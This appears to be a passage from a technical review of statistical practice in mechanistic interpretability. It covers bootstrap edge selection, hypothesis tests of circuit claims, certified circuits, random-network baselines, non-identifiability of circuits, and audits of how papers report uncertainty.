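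An edge with a clear effect of 0.08 logits will almost never appear in the circuit if the cutoff is 0.10 and the dataset is large, so an edge's frequency is not the probability that it matters. *CIRCUS* (2026) calculated frequencies over 25 settings of its discovery method and found that 625 edges, or 2.5%, appeared every time. Their average influence was about 70 times that of edges that appeared once. But across edges, frequency had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of removing the edge, so it is a poor substitute for patching.

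The most frequent edges do not necessarily make a working circuit. In the copying experiment, the edges found under all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. If several routes can do the same job, each sample may select a different one, and keeping only the edges common to every sample would then remove them all. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the discovery at least three times and keeping the edges selected in most runs. Combining their draws this way raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

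### Using the bootstrap to choose edges

The bootstrap can also be part of the discovery method. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used it this way in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, their entry to a competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Some edges had positive EAP-IG scores in some samples and negative scores in others, so it was unclear whether they helped or hurt the model's performance. Over ten samples, this happened to 9.1% of edges for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task and 6.5% for Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

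Their filter draws ten bootstrap datasets, scores every edge on each, and calculates an interval:

average score ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the ten scores) / √10.

The filter keeps an edge only if the interval lies entirely on one side of a threshold. The standard deviation across bootstrap datasets is already the standard error of the score, so dividing it by √10 makes the filter much weaker than one that uses a 95% interval. If the threshold is zero, an edge passes when its score is more than 0.62 standard errors from zero, so about 54% of edges with no average effect would pass instead of 5%.

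Even this weak filter helped on one of the benchmark's two measures, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is higher when a method finds edges that improve performance on the task. On the validation data, the filter raised the ratio for all six combinations of model and task, for example from 2.93 to 3.19 for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. For the test data, Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with integer linear programming, an optimisation method that looks for the connected set of edges with the highest total score. The ratio then improved in four of six cases, but only from 2.49 to 2.51 for GPT-2.

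The other measure, circuit-model distance (CMD), is lower when a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour more closely, including its mistakes. The filter alone raised CMD in four of six validation cases. For Qwen-2.5 on the indirect-object task, it rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Nikankin and colleagues left the filter out of their final method for this measure. They didn't report how much circuits from different samples overlap, so it is unknown whether choosing edges with consistent signs makes the circuit itself more repeatable.

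## Formal hypothesis tests of circuit claims

Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit has a faithfulness of 87%, but that number alone is hard to interpret. A random circuit of the same size might do nearly as well, the rest of the model might perform the task without the circuit, and some of the circuit's edges might be useless. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns these possibilities into five hypothesis tests and applies them to six published circuits.

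Three of the tests compare a circuit with an ideal one, which performs as well as the full model, is the only part of the model that contributes to the task, and has no unnecessary edges. The other two compare it with random circuits. All five use a score for each prompt, such as the logit difference.

### Comparing a circuit with an ideal one

In the **equivalence** test, the researcher runs the circuit and the full model on every prompt and counts how often the circuit scores higher, which should be about half the time if the two are equally good. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's probability of scoring higher is between 0.4 and 0.6, a tolerance of 0.1 around one half. The statistic is the distance between 0.5 and the observed share of prompts on which the circuit scores higher. The p-value comes from a binomial distribution with a success probability of 0.6, the edge of the tolerated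 range. Rejecting the null means the circuit and the model do not perform equally well.

This is a sign test, so the size of each difference between the circuit and the model doesn't matter. A circuit that scores 0.001 logits below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 logits above the model on half the prompts and 3 below it on the rest passes.

The **independence** test knocks out the circuit by patching its edges and runs the rest of the model. If the circuit fully accounts for the model's performance on the task, the scores after the knockout should be statistically independent of the full model's scores, which is the null hypothesis. The test statistic is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures any form of dependence, including nonlinear relationships that correlation can miss. To get a p-value, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the full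 model's scores among the prompts and counts how often the shuffled HSIC exceeds the observed one. Rejecting the null means that the rest of the model still contains information relevant to the task.

Independent scores don't prove that the model needs the circuit. If the rest of the model solved every prompt with a logit difference of 3, its scores would be constant and therefore independent of any other variable, so the circuit would pass the test even though the model didn't need it.

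The **minimality** test checks for unnecessary edges. The researcher removes one edge from the circuit and measures the average absolute change in score. To estimate the change an irrelevant edge would cause, the researcher adds a random path from the model's input to its output, removes one of the added edges, and repeats this with 1,000 or 10,000 random paths. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's edge has a larger effect than 90% of these random edges. Rejecting it means the edge is unnecessary, and a circuit with any such edge is not minimal.

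Shi and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges. In this test the correction favours the circuit, because it makes it harder to call an edge unnecessary. For a circuit of 50 edges, the test would call an edge unnecessary only if that edge beat fewer than about 870 of 1,000 random edges.

The minimality test also treats redundant edges as unnecessary, because removing only one of them changes nothing. Wang and colleagues used a more lenient criterion, under which a head counts as necessary if removing it has an effect once some set of other heads has been removed. A backup head can meet that criterion and still fail the test of Shi and colleagues. But the researcher has to search through many sets of heads, and the lenient criterion has no random reference for how large an effect should be.

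### Comparing a circuit with random ones

In the **sufficiency** test, the researcher computes the average squared difference between the circuit's scores and the model's, then does the same for 100 random circuits. The null hypothesis is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of all random circuits of that kind. The test statistic is how many of the 100 it beats.

If the circuit's true winning rate were exactly 90%, the number of wins out of 100 would follow a binomial distribution:

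- the probability of 95 or more wins is 5.8%
- the probability of 96 or more wins is 2.4%

At the 5% level, the circuit must therefore beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits. A circuit that beats 99% of all random circuits almost always passes, but one that beats 95% passes only 44% of the time. A circuit chosen at random would pass in 5 out of 101 cases, since it would have to rank among the best five of the 101 circuits.

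The difficulty of the test depends on the size of the random circuits. Shi and colleagues build them by adding random input-to-output paths until the circuit has a given number of edges, which can be far more than the candidate has. If the candidate contains the whole mechanism, a random circuit should match it only when it includes all of the candidate's edges.

Large random circuits are easier to outperform than their size suggests, because one missing edge can break the mechanism. Suppose a task depends on 50 edges and a random circuit includes each edge independently with a probability of 90%. It then contains all 50 only 0.5% of the time. Outperforming such circuits shows that the candidate circuit includes most of the important edges, but it may also include many useless ones.

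The **partial necessity** test compares the damage from knocking out the candidate circuit with the damage from knocking out random circuits of the same size. The null hypothesis is that at most 90% of the random knockouts do less damage than knocking out the candidate. Rejecting it means that the candidate matters more than most random circuits. The researcher can draw the random circuits from the edges outside the candidate or from the whole model. Circuits drawn from the whole model may share edges with the candidate.

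### How six circuits did

For two of the six circuits, a compiler called Tracr generated the model's weights from a short program, so the true circuit is known. One of these models reverses a sequence and the other computes how often a token has appeared. The other four circuits are from trained models. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits are in GPT-2 small. The induction circuit, which repeats a sequence seen earlier in the text, is in a two-layer model. The docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function, is in a four-layer model.

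| Test | Compiled circuits | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail (wins 3%) | fail (24%) | fail (7%) | fail (10%) |
| Independence | pass (p = 1.000) | pass (0.669) | fail (0.01) | fail (0.000) | fail (0.01) |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | disputed |
| Beats random circuits with this share of the model's edges | – | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
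| Partial necessity, against edges outside the circuit | – | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Partial necessity, against the whole model | – | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The compiled circuits pass all three idealised tests, which Shi and colleagues take as support for the tests. This support is weak for two of the three. A compiled circuit performs identically to its model, so the sign test has no wins or losses to count and can't be applied. And if a compiled model is always right, its score is the same on every input. A constant score is independent of any other variable, which would explain the p-values of 1.000.

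The induction circuit passes two of the three tests. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits pass none, but they clearly outperform random circuits, even those with 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

They also removed edges from each circuit one at a time, starting with those with the smallest effect. They could remove about 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's edges with little loss of faithfulness. Removing more edges sometimes made the indirect-object circuit more faithful again, probably because some of its heads lower the model's score for the right answer.

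The equivalence results don't necessarily mean that these circuits are bad. The indirect-object circuit scores below the model on 76% of prompts, which is consistent with its reproducing 87% of the average logit difference. Failing this test shows that a circuit is consistently weaker than the model, and a faithfulness score with a confidence interval would show how much weaker.

### Circuits that pass because there is little data

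A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they fail to reject the null hypothesis. With few prompts, the tests rarely reject it, so almost any circuit passes. In an ordinary test, by contrast, too little data makes a discovery harder.

With six prompts, a circuit can perform worse than the model on all six and still pass the equivalence test, because the p-value is 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold. With 40 prompts, it can perform worse on 29 and still pass.

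The remedy is to reverse the hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes that the circuit's probability of winning lies outside 0.4 to 0.6, and the circuit passes only if the test rejects this hypothesis. The researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the win probability and checks that all of it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level. Medical researchers use tests of this form to show that a generic drug works like the original.

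| Prompts | Wins that pass the original test | Wins that pass the reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 to 6 | none |
| 40 | 11 to 29 | none |
| 100 | 32 to 68 | 49 to 51 |
| 1,000 | about 375 to 625 | about 427 to 573 |

With 40 prompts, even exactly 20 wins would not pass the reversed test, because a circuit with a true win probability of 0.6 gets 20 wins or fewer too often. If the circuit and the model are equally good, it takes about 215 prompts for an 80% chance of passing. More data makes a good circuit more likely to pass this test, whereas it made the circuit more likely to fail the original one. The researcher can also replace the win probability with the average difference in logits and require its confidence interval to lie within a range such as ±0.3. This uses the sizes of the differences, which the sign test discards.

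Sample size matters most for the induction circuit, the only trained circuit that passed the independence test. Its dataset has 40 sequences. The HSIC rounds to 0.001 for the induction, indirect-object and docstring circuits, but the p-value is 0.669 for induction and 0.01 for the other two. HSIC values from different tasks aren't directly comparable, so the induction scores may be independent. But with 40 sequences, even a standard correlation test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the induction circuit accounts for all of the model's performance on the task.

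To reverse the independence test, the researcher must choose how much dependence to tolerate, and HSIC has no natural scale for this. A correlation is easier to interpret, though it captures only linear dependence. The researcher could require a 90% interval for the correlation to lie within ±0.2, which takes at least 69 prompts even if the observed correlation is zero. With 40 prompts, the interval would reach from about −0.26 to 0.26.

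Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the desired outcome in these tests is to retain the null and that they did not study how often the tests miss a real difference. The minimality test has the same weakness, since a circuit passes when the test rejects no edge. However, its power depends on the number of random edges, and using 1,000 or more makes this weakness a minor concern.

### Other problems with the five tests

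The sufficiency test's p-value accounts for the random sampling of circuits but not of prompts. Each circuit's error is an average over a dataset, and the binomial calculation treats that average as exact. With 10,000 random circuits instead of 100, a researcher could establish very precisely that the candidate beats 90% of random circuits on one set of 40 prompts, but the result might still change with another 40. The partial necessity test has the same limitation.

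Bootstrapping the prompts would show how much the result depends on them. If the researcher stores the error of every circuit on every prompt, they can recompute the average errors of the candidate and the 100 random circuits for each resample, then count how many random circuits the candidate beats. The spread of this count across resamples measures the dependence.

The permutation test for independence can produce a p-value of zero, because it divides the number of shuffles that exceed the observed value by the total number of shuffles. The 0.000 for Greater-Than may be such a case. A p-value of zero would mean that the result is impossible under the null hypothesis, which no finite number of shuffles can show. Adding 1 to both the count and the total fixes this, because the observed arrangement is also one of the possible ones. The correction would probably not change any conclusion here,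 but with ten shuffles the uncorrected test would wrongly reject independence about 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the docstring circuit is minimal. Its main table and text count the circuit as minimal, but the appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as minimal and reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from random ones. The main text also notes that some edges can be removed without loss, because the random edges all have effects close to zero and are easy to exceed. The table's caption defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, although for these three tests a tick has to mean that the null was retained. The minimality of the docstring circuit is best treated as unresolved.

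In the knockout tests for the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, patching every edge in the model did less damage than patching only the circuit. This happened when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, but not when Shi and colleagues set activations to zero. A likely reason is that patching everything gives the model's normal output on the corrupted prompt, whereas patching only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts, and the unpatched parts can push the output further from the original than the corrupted prompt would. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage is not enough to judge a circuit.

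*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) documents a related problem with tests that keep the circuit and replace everything else: whether the test could distinguish the named heads from random ones depended on the replacement value. When about a thousand heads received values far from their normal outputs, the later layers got input unlike any they had received before, and the ranking of head sets became unreliable. The ranking worked when the replacement values were averages over a matched set of prompts. The final 189 heads alone then outperformed the intact model, so they too would fail an equivalence test with enough prompts. A researcher who finds no difference between a circuit and random circuits should try another replacement value before concluding that the circuit is worthless.

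Shi and colleagues also note that whether a circuit passes depends on how researchers measure its size and choose the random reference. They tested each circuit in its original experimental setup, although circuits often change with the setup. They warn that researchers could try many versions of the tests and report only the favourable ones.

### Random circuits are easy to beat

Later papers confirm that a comparison with random circuits of the same size rarely separates good circuits from mediocre ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of equal size, and all 75 beat every random set. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, circuits that reached 85% faithfulness beat random ones by 86 to 94 percentage points in four models. If every circuit passes by a wide margin, passing is a minimum requirement and doesn't help researchers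 choose between circuits.

The baseline is still worth measuring because it isn't always zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that random circuits had faithfulness scores of about 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and ARC Challenge. Once the circuit was removed, the rest of the model scored about as low for every discovery method, even though some methods found much better circuits than others. A low score for the rest of the model therefore doesn't show that the circuit is good, because both can be too incomplete to do the task.

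The comparison is also unfair because the candidate was found by searching through thousands of edges, while the random circuits were drawn without any search. Sampling more random circuits doesn't correct this. Testing on held-out prompts removes the advantage of fitting noise in one dataset, but a circuit found by search will still tend to contain edges that affect any output. A fairer null would use the same search procedure to find the comparison circuits.

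*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* does this for sets of attention heads in Pythia-410M. The prompts contain 200 symbols, of which either 50 or 150 are the letter B, and the search looks for up to 12 heads that carry the effect of this count on the model's choice between two words. Each low-count prompt has a matching high-count prompt. The null hypothesis is that the labels "low" and "high" are interchangeable, and the test works as follows:

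1. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two labels.
2. Repeat the whole search on the relabelled data: rank all 384 heads, shortlist 192, patch these one by one, keep 48, and add heads greedily.
3. Measure how much of the count effect the selected heads carry.
4. Do this 99 times and compare the results with the real one.

The real search gave 2.69 logits, and none of the 99 relabelled searches reached this, so p = 1/100, the smallest value the test could produce. The paper notes that rejecting the null doesn't prove that the mechanism is unique. The test was possible for only one of the paper's four ways of ordering the symbols, because the other three allow only one prompt for each count.

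Repeating the search is a clear improvement, but this null is also easy to reject. The statistic can't exceed the average difference between the two conditions, and randomly swapping labels shrinks that difference. If the true difference is about 3 logits, the relabelled difference over 96 pairs will typically be about 0.3. The result therefore shows that the model responds to the count and that the selected heads carry much of this response, but not that they carry more than another set of 12 would.

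The paper uses random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as a comparison. On a task with reports in ordinary English, removing eight heads chosen only on the symbol prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the matched random sets. Some further comparisons also match heads by the size of their output. Matching makes the comparison stricter, since a random set from the whole model may consist mostly of heads that do very little. A circuit that the same method found for a different task would be a stricter comparison still.

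### Certificates and proofs instead of tests

Two papers from 2026 offer guarantees instead of hypothesis tests. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that certain edges stay in a circuit when a few prompts in the dataset change. Its procedure deletes each prompt with a fixed probability, runs the discovery method on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. An edge enters the certified circuit only if, with 99.9% confidence, the discovery method selects it in more than a set share of such subsets, for example 95%. The procedure certifies edges that the discovery method almost never selects as outside the circuit, and abstains on the rest.

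The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone replaces r prompts. If the random deletion happens to remove all r of them, the changed dataset leaves exactly the same prompts as the original. With a deletion probability of p, this happens with probability pʳ, so the share of subsets that select the edge can fall by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge selected in more than a share τ of subsets is therefore still selected in more than half of them as long as

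τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5, or r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log(p).

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the paper's default for image models, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to only one example. Covering 59 changes with the same τ requires deleting 99% of the examples in each run, which works only with large datasets. The guarantee is also slightly weaker than the paper's statement that the circuit stays unchanged, because an edge selected in just over half of the new subsets would no longer meet the 95% threshold, and the procedure might abstain on it.

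In GPT-2 small, certified circuits, which drop unstable edges, matched the 100% accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges on the indirect-object task and 75% fewer on the Greater-Than task. Anani and colleagues tuned p and τ for each language task and reported the best setting, so these reductions may be somewhat optimistic. Reusing stored results kept the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single discovery run.

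Like a high Jaccard index, a certificate of this kind shows that a circuit is stable, not that it is faithful. Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of the model's behaviour.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) addresses faithfulness instead. It uses software that proves properties of neural networks, so its guarantee covers every input in a small region and has no sampling error. According to Anani and colleagues, the proofs are feasible only for small models and simple image datasets.

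Their paper also shows that "minimal" can mean several things. Under the weakest definition, the circuit contains at least one component whose removal breaks its faithfulness. A stronger definition requires this of every component, and the strongest requires that no smaller faithful circuit exists. Shi and colleagues' minimality test checks edges one at a time, so it corresponds to the middle definition. A circuit can pass it even if a completely different circuit with half as many edges would be just as faithful.

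### The dead salmon and the random network

A researcher can also test a circuit claim by running the same analysis on a network with random weights. If the analysis finds an equally convincing explanation there, its result on the real network isn't evidence of anything that network learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, takes its title from a brain-imaging demonstration. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the task, because the researchers ran thousands of tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

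The paper reproduces the effect using BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level. According to the paper, a correction for multiple comparisons should remove them, as with the salmon.

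In a second result from the same network, a simple classifier trained on the random activations predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance. No correction removes this result, because the activations do contain the information. Even random weights give "awful" and "wonderful" different vectors, and the classifier can learn which is which. The classifier's success therefore doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

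The proposed remedy is a Monte Carlo test. The researcher applies the full method to the real network, then to B randomised copies, and counts the copies that do at least as well:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with a score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With B copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 copies and 0.0099 for 100. The test is valid for any B, but it cannot reach the 5% level with fewer than 19 copies.

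The paper applies the test with 100 randomised copies to three kinds of information that classifiers can read from activations:

- **Sentiment.** Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the randomised networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers were significantly better.
- **Geographic location of place names, in Pythia-160M.** The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the trained layers raised it slightly, so the final layers did beat the null.

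These results show how much of the information was already in the input, which a comparison with random guessing does not reveal. The other layers may still contain the information.

### What a random network shows about patching

For plain activation patching, a null based on an untrained model is often too easy to reject. An untrained model has no real preference for "Mary" over "John", so patching a head should have little average effect, and most heads that matter in the trained model would have larger effects. Rejecting the null shows that the effect comes from training, which few readers would have doubted.

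The null is more informative for normalised heatmaps. Suppose the clean and corrupted prompts differ in one token and the researcher copies clean activations into the corrupted run. Patching the residual stream at that token before the first layer, or at the final position after the last layer, restores the clean output completely in any network. A heatmap with strong effects at the changed token in early layers and at the final position in late layers therefore partly reflects the architecture. A random network would produce the same two extremes, so only the path between them can show what training added.

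Randomised networks matter most when the patching method includes a trained component. In some studies, researchers train a function to transform the activations instead of swapping a whole head's output. They swap part of the transformed version, then transform it back. They do this to find where the network stores a variable of a proposed algorithm, such as the position of a name. They then measure how often the output after a swap matches the algorithm's prediction.

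Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that almost any network can be matched to any algorithm if the function that maps the network's activations to the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex. In their experiments, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for the indirect-object task with a score of 100%. The smallest Pythia models also matched, although they can't do the task even after training. The function was evidently performing the computation that a researcher would have attributed to the model.

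Requiring the transformation to be linear avoids this form of the problem, but the result then depends on the assumption that the model stores information linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that the transformation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. A researcher can therefore compare the complexity of the transformations needed for the trained and random networks, which may be more informative than a p-value for accuracy alone.

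Full randomisation also removes grammar, word meanings and everything else the model learned, so beating this baseline doesn't show that the model has a specific mechanism for indirect objects. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests alternatives closer to the trained model, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained checkpoint. Each choice tests a different claim, so a paper should report which one it used. Some also take a lot of compute. Patching 144 heads on 100 prompt pairs takes 14,400 patched runs, and repeating this for 100 randomised networks takes 1.44 million more.

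The paper explicitly exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them. A sweep that only produces a shortlist therefore doesn't need a hundred random networks.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

More than one circuit may beat every null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny system whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X.

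The output is correct on every possible input whether the researcher keeps only A and sets B to zero, keeps only B and sets A to zero, or keeps both, so all three circuits are perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both components, but it gives no reason to choose A over B, because the system is symmetrical.

This problem is called non-identifiability, which means the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. More prompts don't distinguish the three circuits, since all three have zero error on every prompt. Even a very small p-value doesn't distinguish circuit A from circuit B, because it compares each circuit with chance and would be the same for both.

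The example also shows why redundant mechanisms do badly on the tests of Shi and colleagues. The circuit with only A fails partial necessity because knocking out A does no damage while B still works. The circuit with both fails minimality because either component can be removed without reducing performance. No circuit passes every test, even though the system is completely understood. The backup heads for the indirect-object task create the same difficulty in GPT-2 small, which may partly explain why the indirect-object circuit fails.

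Small trained networks can also have more than one explanation that fits perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and enumerated every possible circuit. In one example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit often had several consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed. Starting from a proposed algorithm didn't give a unique explanation either, because the network matched two different algorithms perfectly, each in more than one place.

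Results from such tiny networks don't prove that every circuit in a large model has perfect rivals, and nobody can enumerate a large model's circuits to check. But large models have far more components, including known backups, and resampling the prompts can give quite different circuits with almost the same accuracy, as one would expect if many rivals exist.

In the two-component example, a new kind of intervention can distinguish the candidate circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the full system outputs 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0, so this result rules it out, and the matching intervention on B rules out the circuit with only A. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result. In a large model, it is hard to know which components to combine, because one route may take over from another only on certain prompts. Until researchers find interventions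 that separate the candidates, they should publish both circuits and report that either route is enough.

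## How often published patching results report uncertainty

Méloux and colleagues write that researchers seldom report uncertainty estimates or stability analyses for circuits, but they give no count. Two recent audits of interpretability papers did not count this either. Individual papers show which kinds of uncertainty researchers report and which they omit.

### What individual papers report

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used an early form of patching to find which parts of GPT-2 carry gender bias. For prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", they measured how strongly the model preferred a continuation that fits the nurse ("was caring") to one that fits the farmer ("was screaming"). They then changed "she" to "he", copied one head's attention pattern from the altered sentence into the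 original, and averaged the effect over many sentences. The main heatmap shows these averages for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

That heatmap is based on 87 sentences selected from an original 160. Vig and colleagues dropped the sentences where changing the pronoun had a negative total effect on the bias measure, and then dropped the weakest quarter of the rest. The average total effect was 0.249 on the 87 sentences and 0.115 on all 160. A confidence interval around 0.249 would apply only to sentences on which the model shows a fairly clear bias. The filter probably didn't determine which heads ranked highest, because the paper reports that the strongest heads overlapped substantially across versions of the dataset. But it roughly doubled the average total effect, a far larger change than most sampling errors would cause.

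In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, added random noise to the subject of each sentence, and restored one internal state at a time, using ten noise draws per fact. The heatmaps in the main text show only averages, but an appendix redraws them as line plots with 95% confidence intervals. According to the caption, these confirm that the peaks differ significantly from the other effects.

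The caption doesn't explain how Meng and colleagues calculated the intervals. If they treated the ten noise draws for a fact as ten separate facts, the intervals could be up to √10, or about 3.2, times too narrow. Facts about the same relation, such as the sport a person plays, also share templates, so they may not be independent. The main finding would very likely hold under a stricter calculation. The peak effect was 8.7 percentage points, and even if effects had a standard deviation of 30 points across facts, 1,000 independent facts would give a margin of error of about 1.9 points.

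The table compares these two papers with five from 2026. It is an illustrative selection, not a survey.

| Paper | Prompts | Uncertainty shown | Correction for many tests | Separate evaluation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues, 2020 | 87 sentences for the main head sweep, 2,873 for neurons | Standard deviations for some total effects | Heads ranked, not tested | Head sweep repeated on other datasets |
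| Meng and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 facts | 95% intervals over facts, in an appendix | None for the patching results | Same facts reused for other models |
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues, 2026 | 1,000 pairs | 95% intervals over pairs for 26 heads | None in the intervals | The 26 heads came from earlier work |
| Mazaheri, 2026 | 140 in the repeated sweep | Significance tests, and four runs with different donor prompts | Benjamini-Hochberg within each sweep | Same 140 prompts in all four runs |
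| *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, 2026 | 96 pairs in the search | Intervals over unique pairs | A permutation test repeats the whole search | Selected heads tested on a second task |
| Basu and colleagues, 2026 | 144 medical hazards | 95% intervals over cases | Only for sparse-autoencoder features | Layer and direction chosen on the same cases |
| Méloux and colleagues, 2026 | Not given in the setup | Mean and CV of circuit overlap over 100 bootstrap datasets | Not applicable | Error defined on the discovery dataset |

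The newer papers in the table report more about uncertainty, but this is weak evidence of a trend. Most of them were included because they deal with statistical questions, and ordinary patching papers from 2026 may report much less.

A published interval may also cover only part of the uncertainty. Basu and colleagues searched the 28 layers of a language model for the one where detected and missed hazards differed most, then calculated a correction direction from those same cases and tested it on them. Their interval for corrected misses covers the sampling of cases but not the choice of layer and direction. Reusing the data should favour the intervention, but it still spoiled six cases while correcting six others, so the reuse strengthens their main conclusion. The reuse is more of a problem for their best result with this model, where a related method corrected 19 of 79 misses. That figure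 comes from the strongest of five settings, again with a direction calculated from the same cases.

Other researchers later reported uncertainty for some well-known circuits. People usually quote the 87% faithfulness of Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit without an uncertainty estimate, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues published intervals for its heads four years later. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, by Hanna, Liu and Variengien, described the Greater-Than circuit in 2023. Shi and colleagues compared it with random circuits in 2024, and Méloux and colleagues then resampled the data for the same task. Bhaskar and colleagues later compared sample sizes for ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, but did not report the variation between samples.

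A standard deviation in a patching paper may describe variation across heads rather than across prompts. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its average effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. This picks out heads that are unusual compared with other heads, but it doesn't measure how much a head's own average would change with another 500 prompts.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) has separate validation and test data, which lets researchers tune a method without using the test prompts, but this doesn't show whether a small difference between methods is real. For example, Nikankin and colleagues raised a circuit's score from 2.49 to 2.51 on the test data. Readers would need a confidence interval for the paired difference to know whether another set of test prompts could reverse the order.

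### Two audits of interpretability papers

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For patching, one such assumption is that the intervention doesn't activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant. Lin and Liu chose ten papers to represent several methods, and one coder read them. None had a section dedicated to these assumptions, six discussed them partly, and four did not state them. Five papers treated a measure such as faithfulness as sufficient support for a causal claim, and another three did so in part.

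In a second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. This adds little, because they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section could hardly appear. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa 0.26). Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a performance measure for an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Under the stricter rule, these included two of the seven papers on activation patching and all six on sparse autoencoders.

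These counts don't measure how often papers report statistical uncertainty, because a paper can state every causal assumption without giving any confidence intervals, or give correct intervals for an effect it misinterprets. Lin and Liu say their sample is too small and selective to estimate how common the problem is.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. They ranked both on three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. Activation patching belongs to the second level. They counted phrases such as "the circuit" or "the model encodes" as third-level claims because such wording can imply that a mechanism is unique or necessary. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation under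 human oversight.

The wording was stronger than the method supported in 53.5% of claims, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%. The figure falls to 47% if claims that exceed the evidence only through a definite article or a conventional verb don't count. The 16 papers on circuit discovery had an average rate of 64%.

This study also shows that an interval can omit the main source of uncertainty. Joshi and colleagues resampled whole papers, much as a patching researcher resamples whole templates. But when seven language models rated all the claims with the same instructions, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, a wider range than the published interval. The papers also weren't a random sample of the field. The coding rules classify one important word, "encodes", inconsistently, as a third-level term in the annotation guide but a first-level one in the checklist that Joshi and colleagues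 recommend to authors. The safest conclusion is that strong wording is common. The study did not count how often papers reported confidence intervals.

### Older counts for machine learning

Direct counts of intervals and tests exist for machine learning in general, but they are now dated. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS – Not Even Wrong?*, screened 679 abstracts from the 2017 edition of NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, and assessed 121 papers that introduced methods for supervised learning. Of these, 32% gave confidence intervals for performance and 3% made a formal statistical comparison. None of the papers that gave intervals explained the calculation or cited a source for it.

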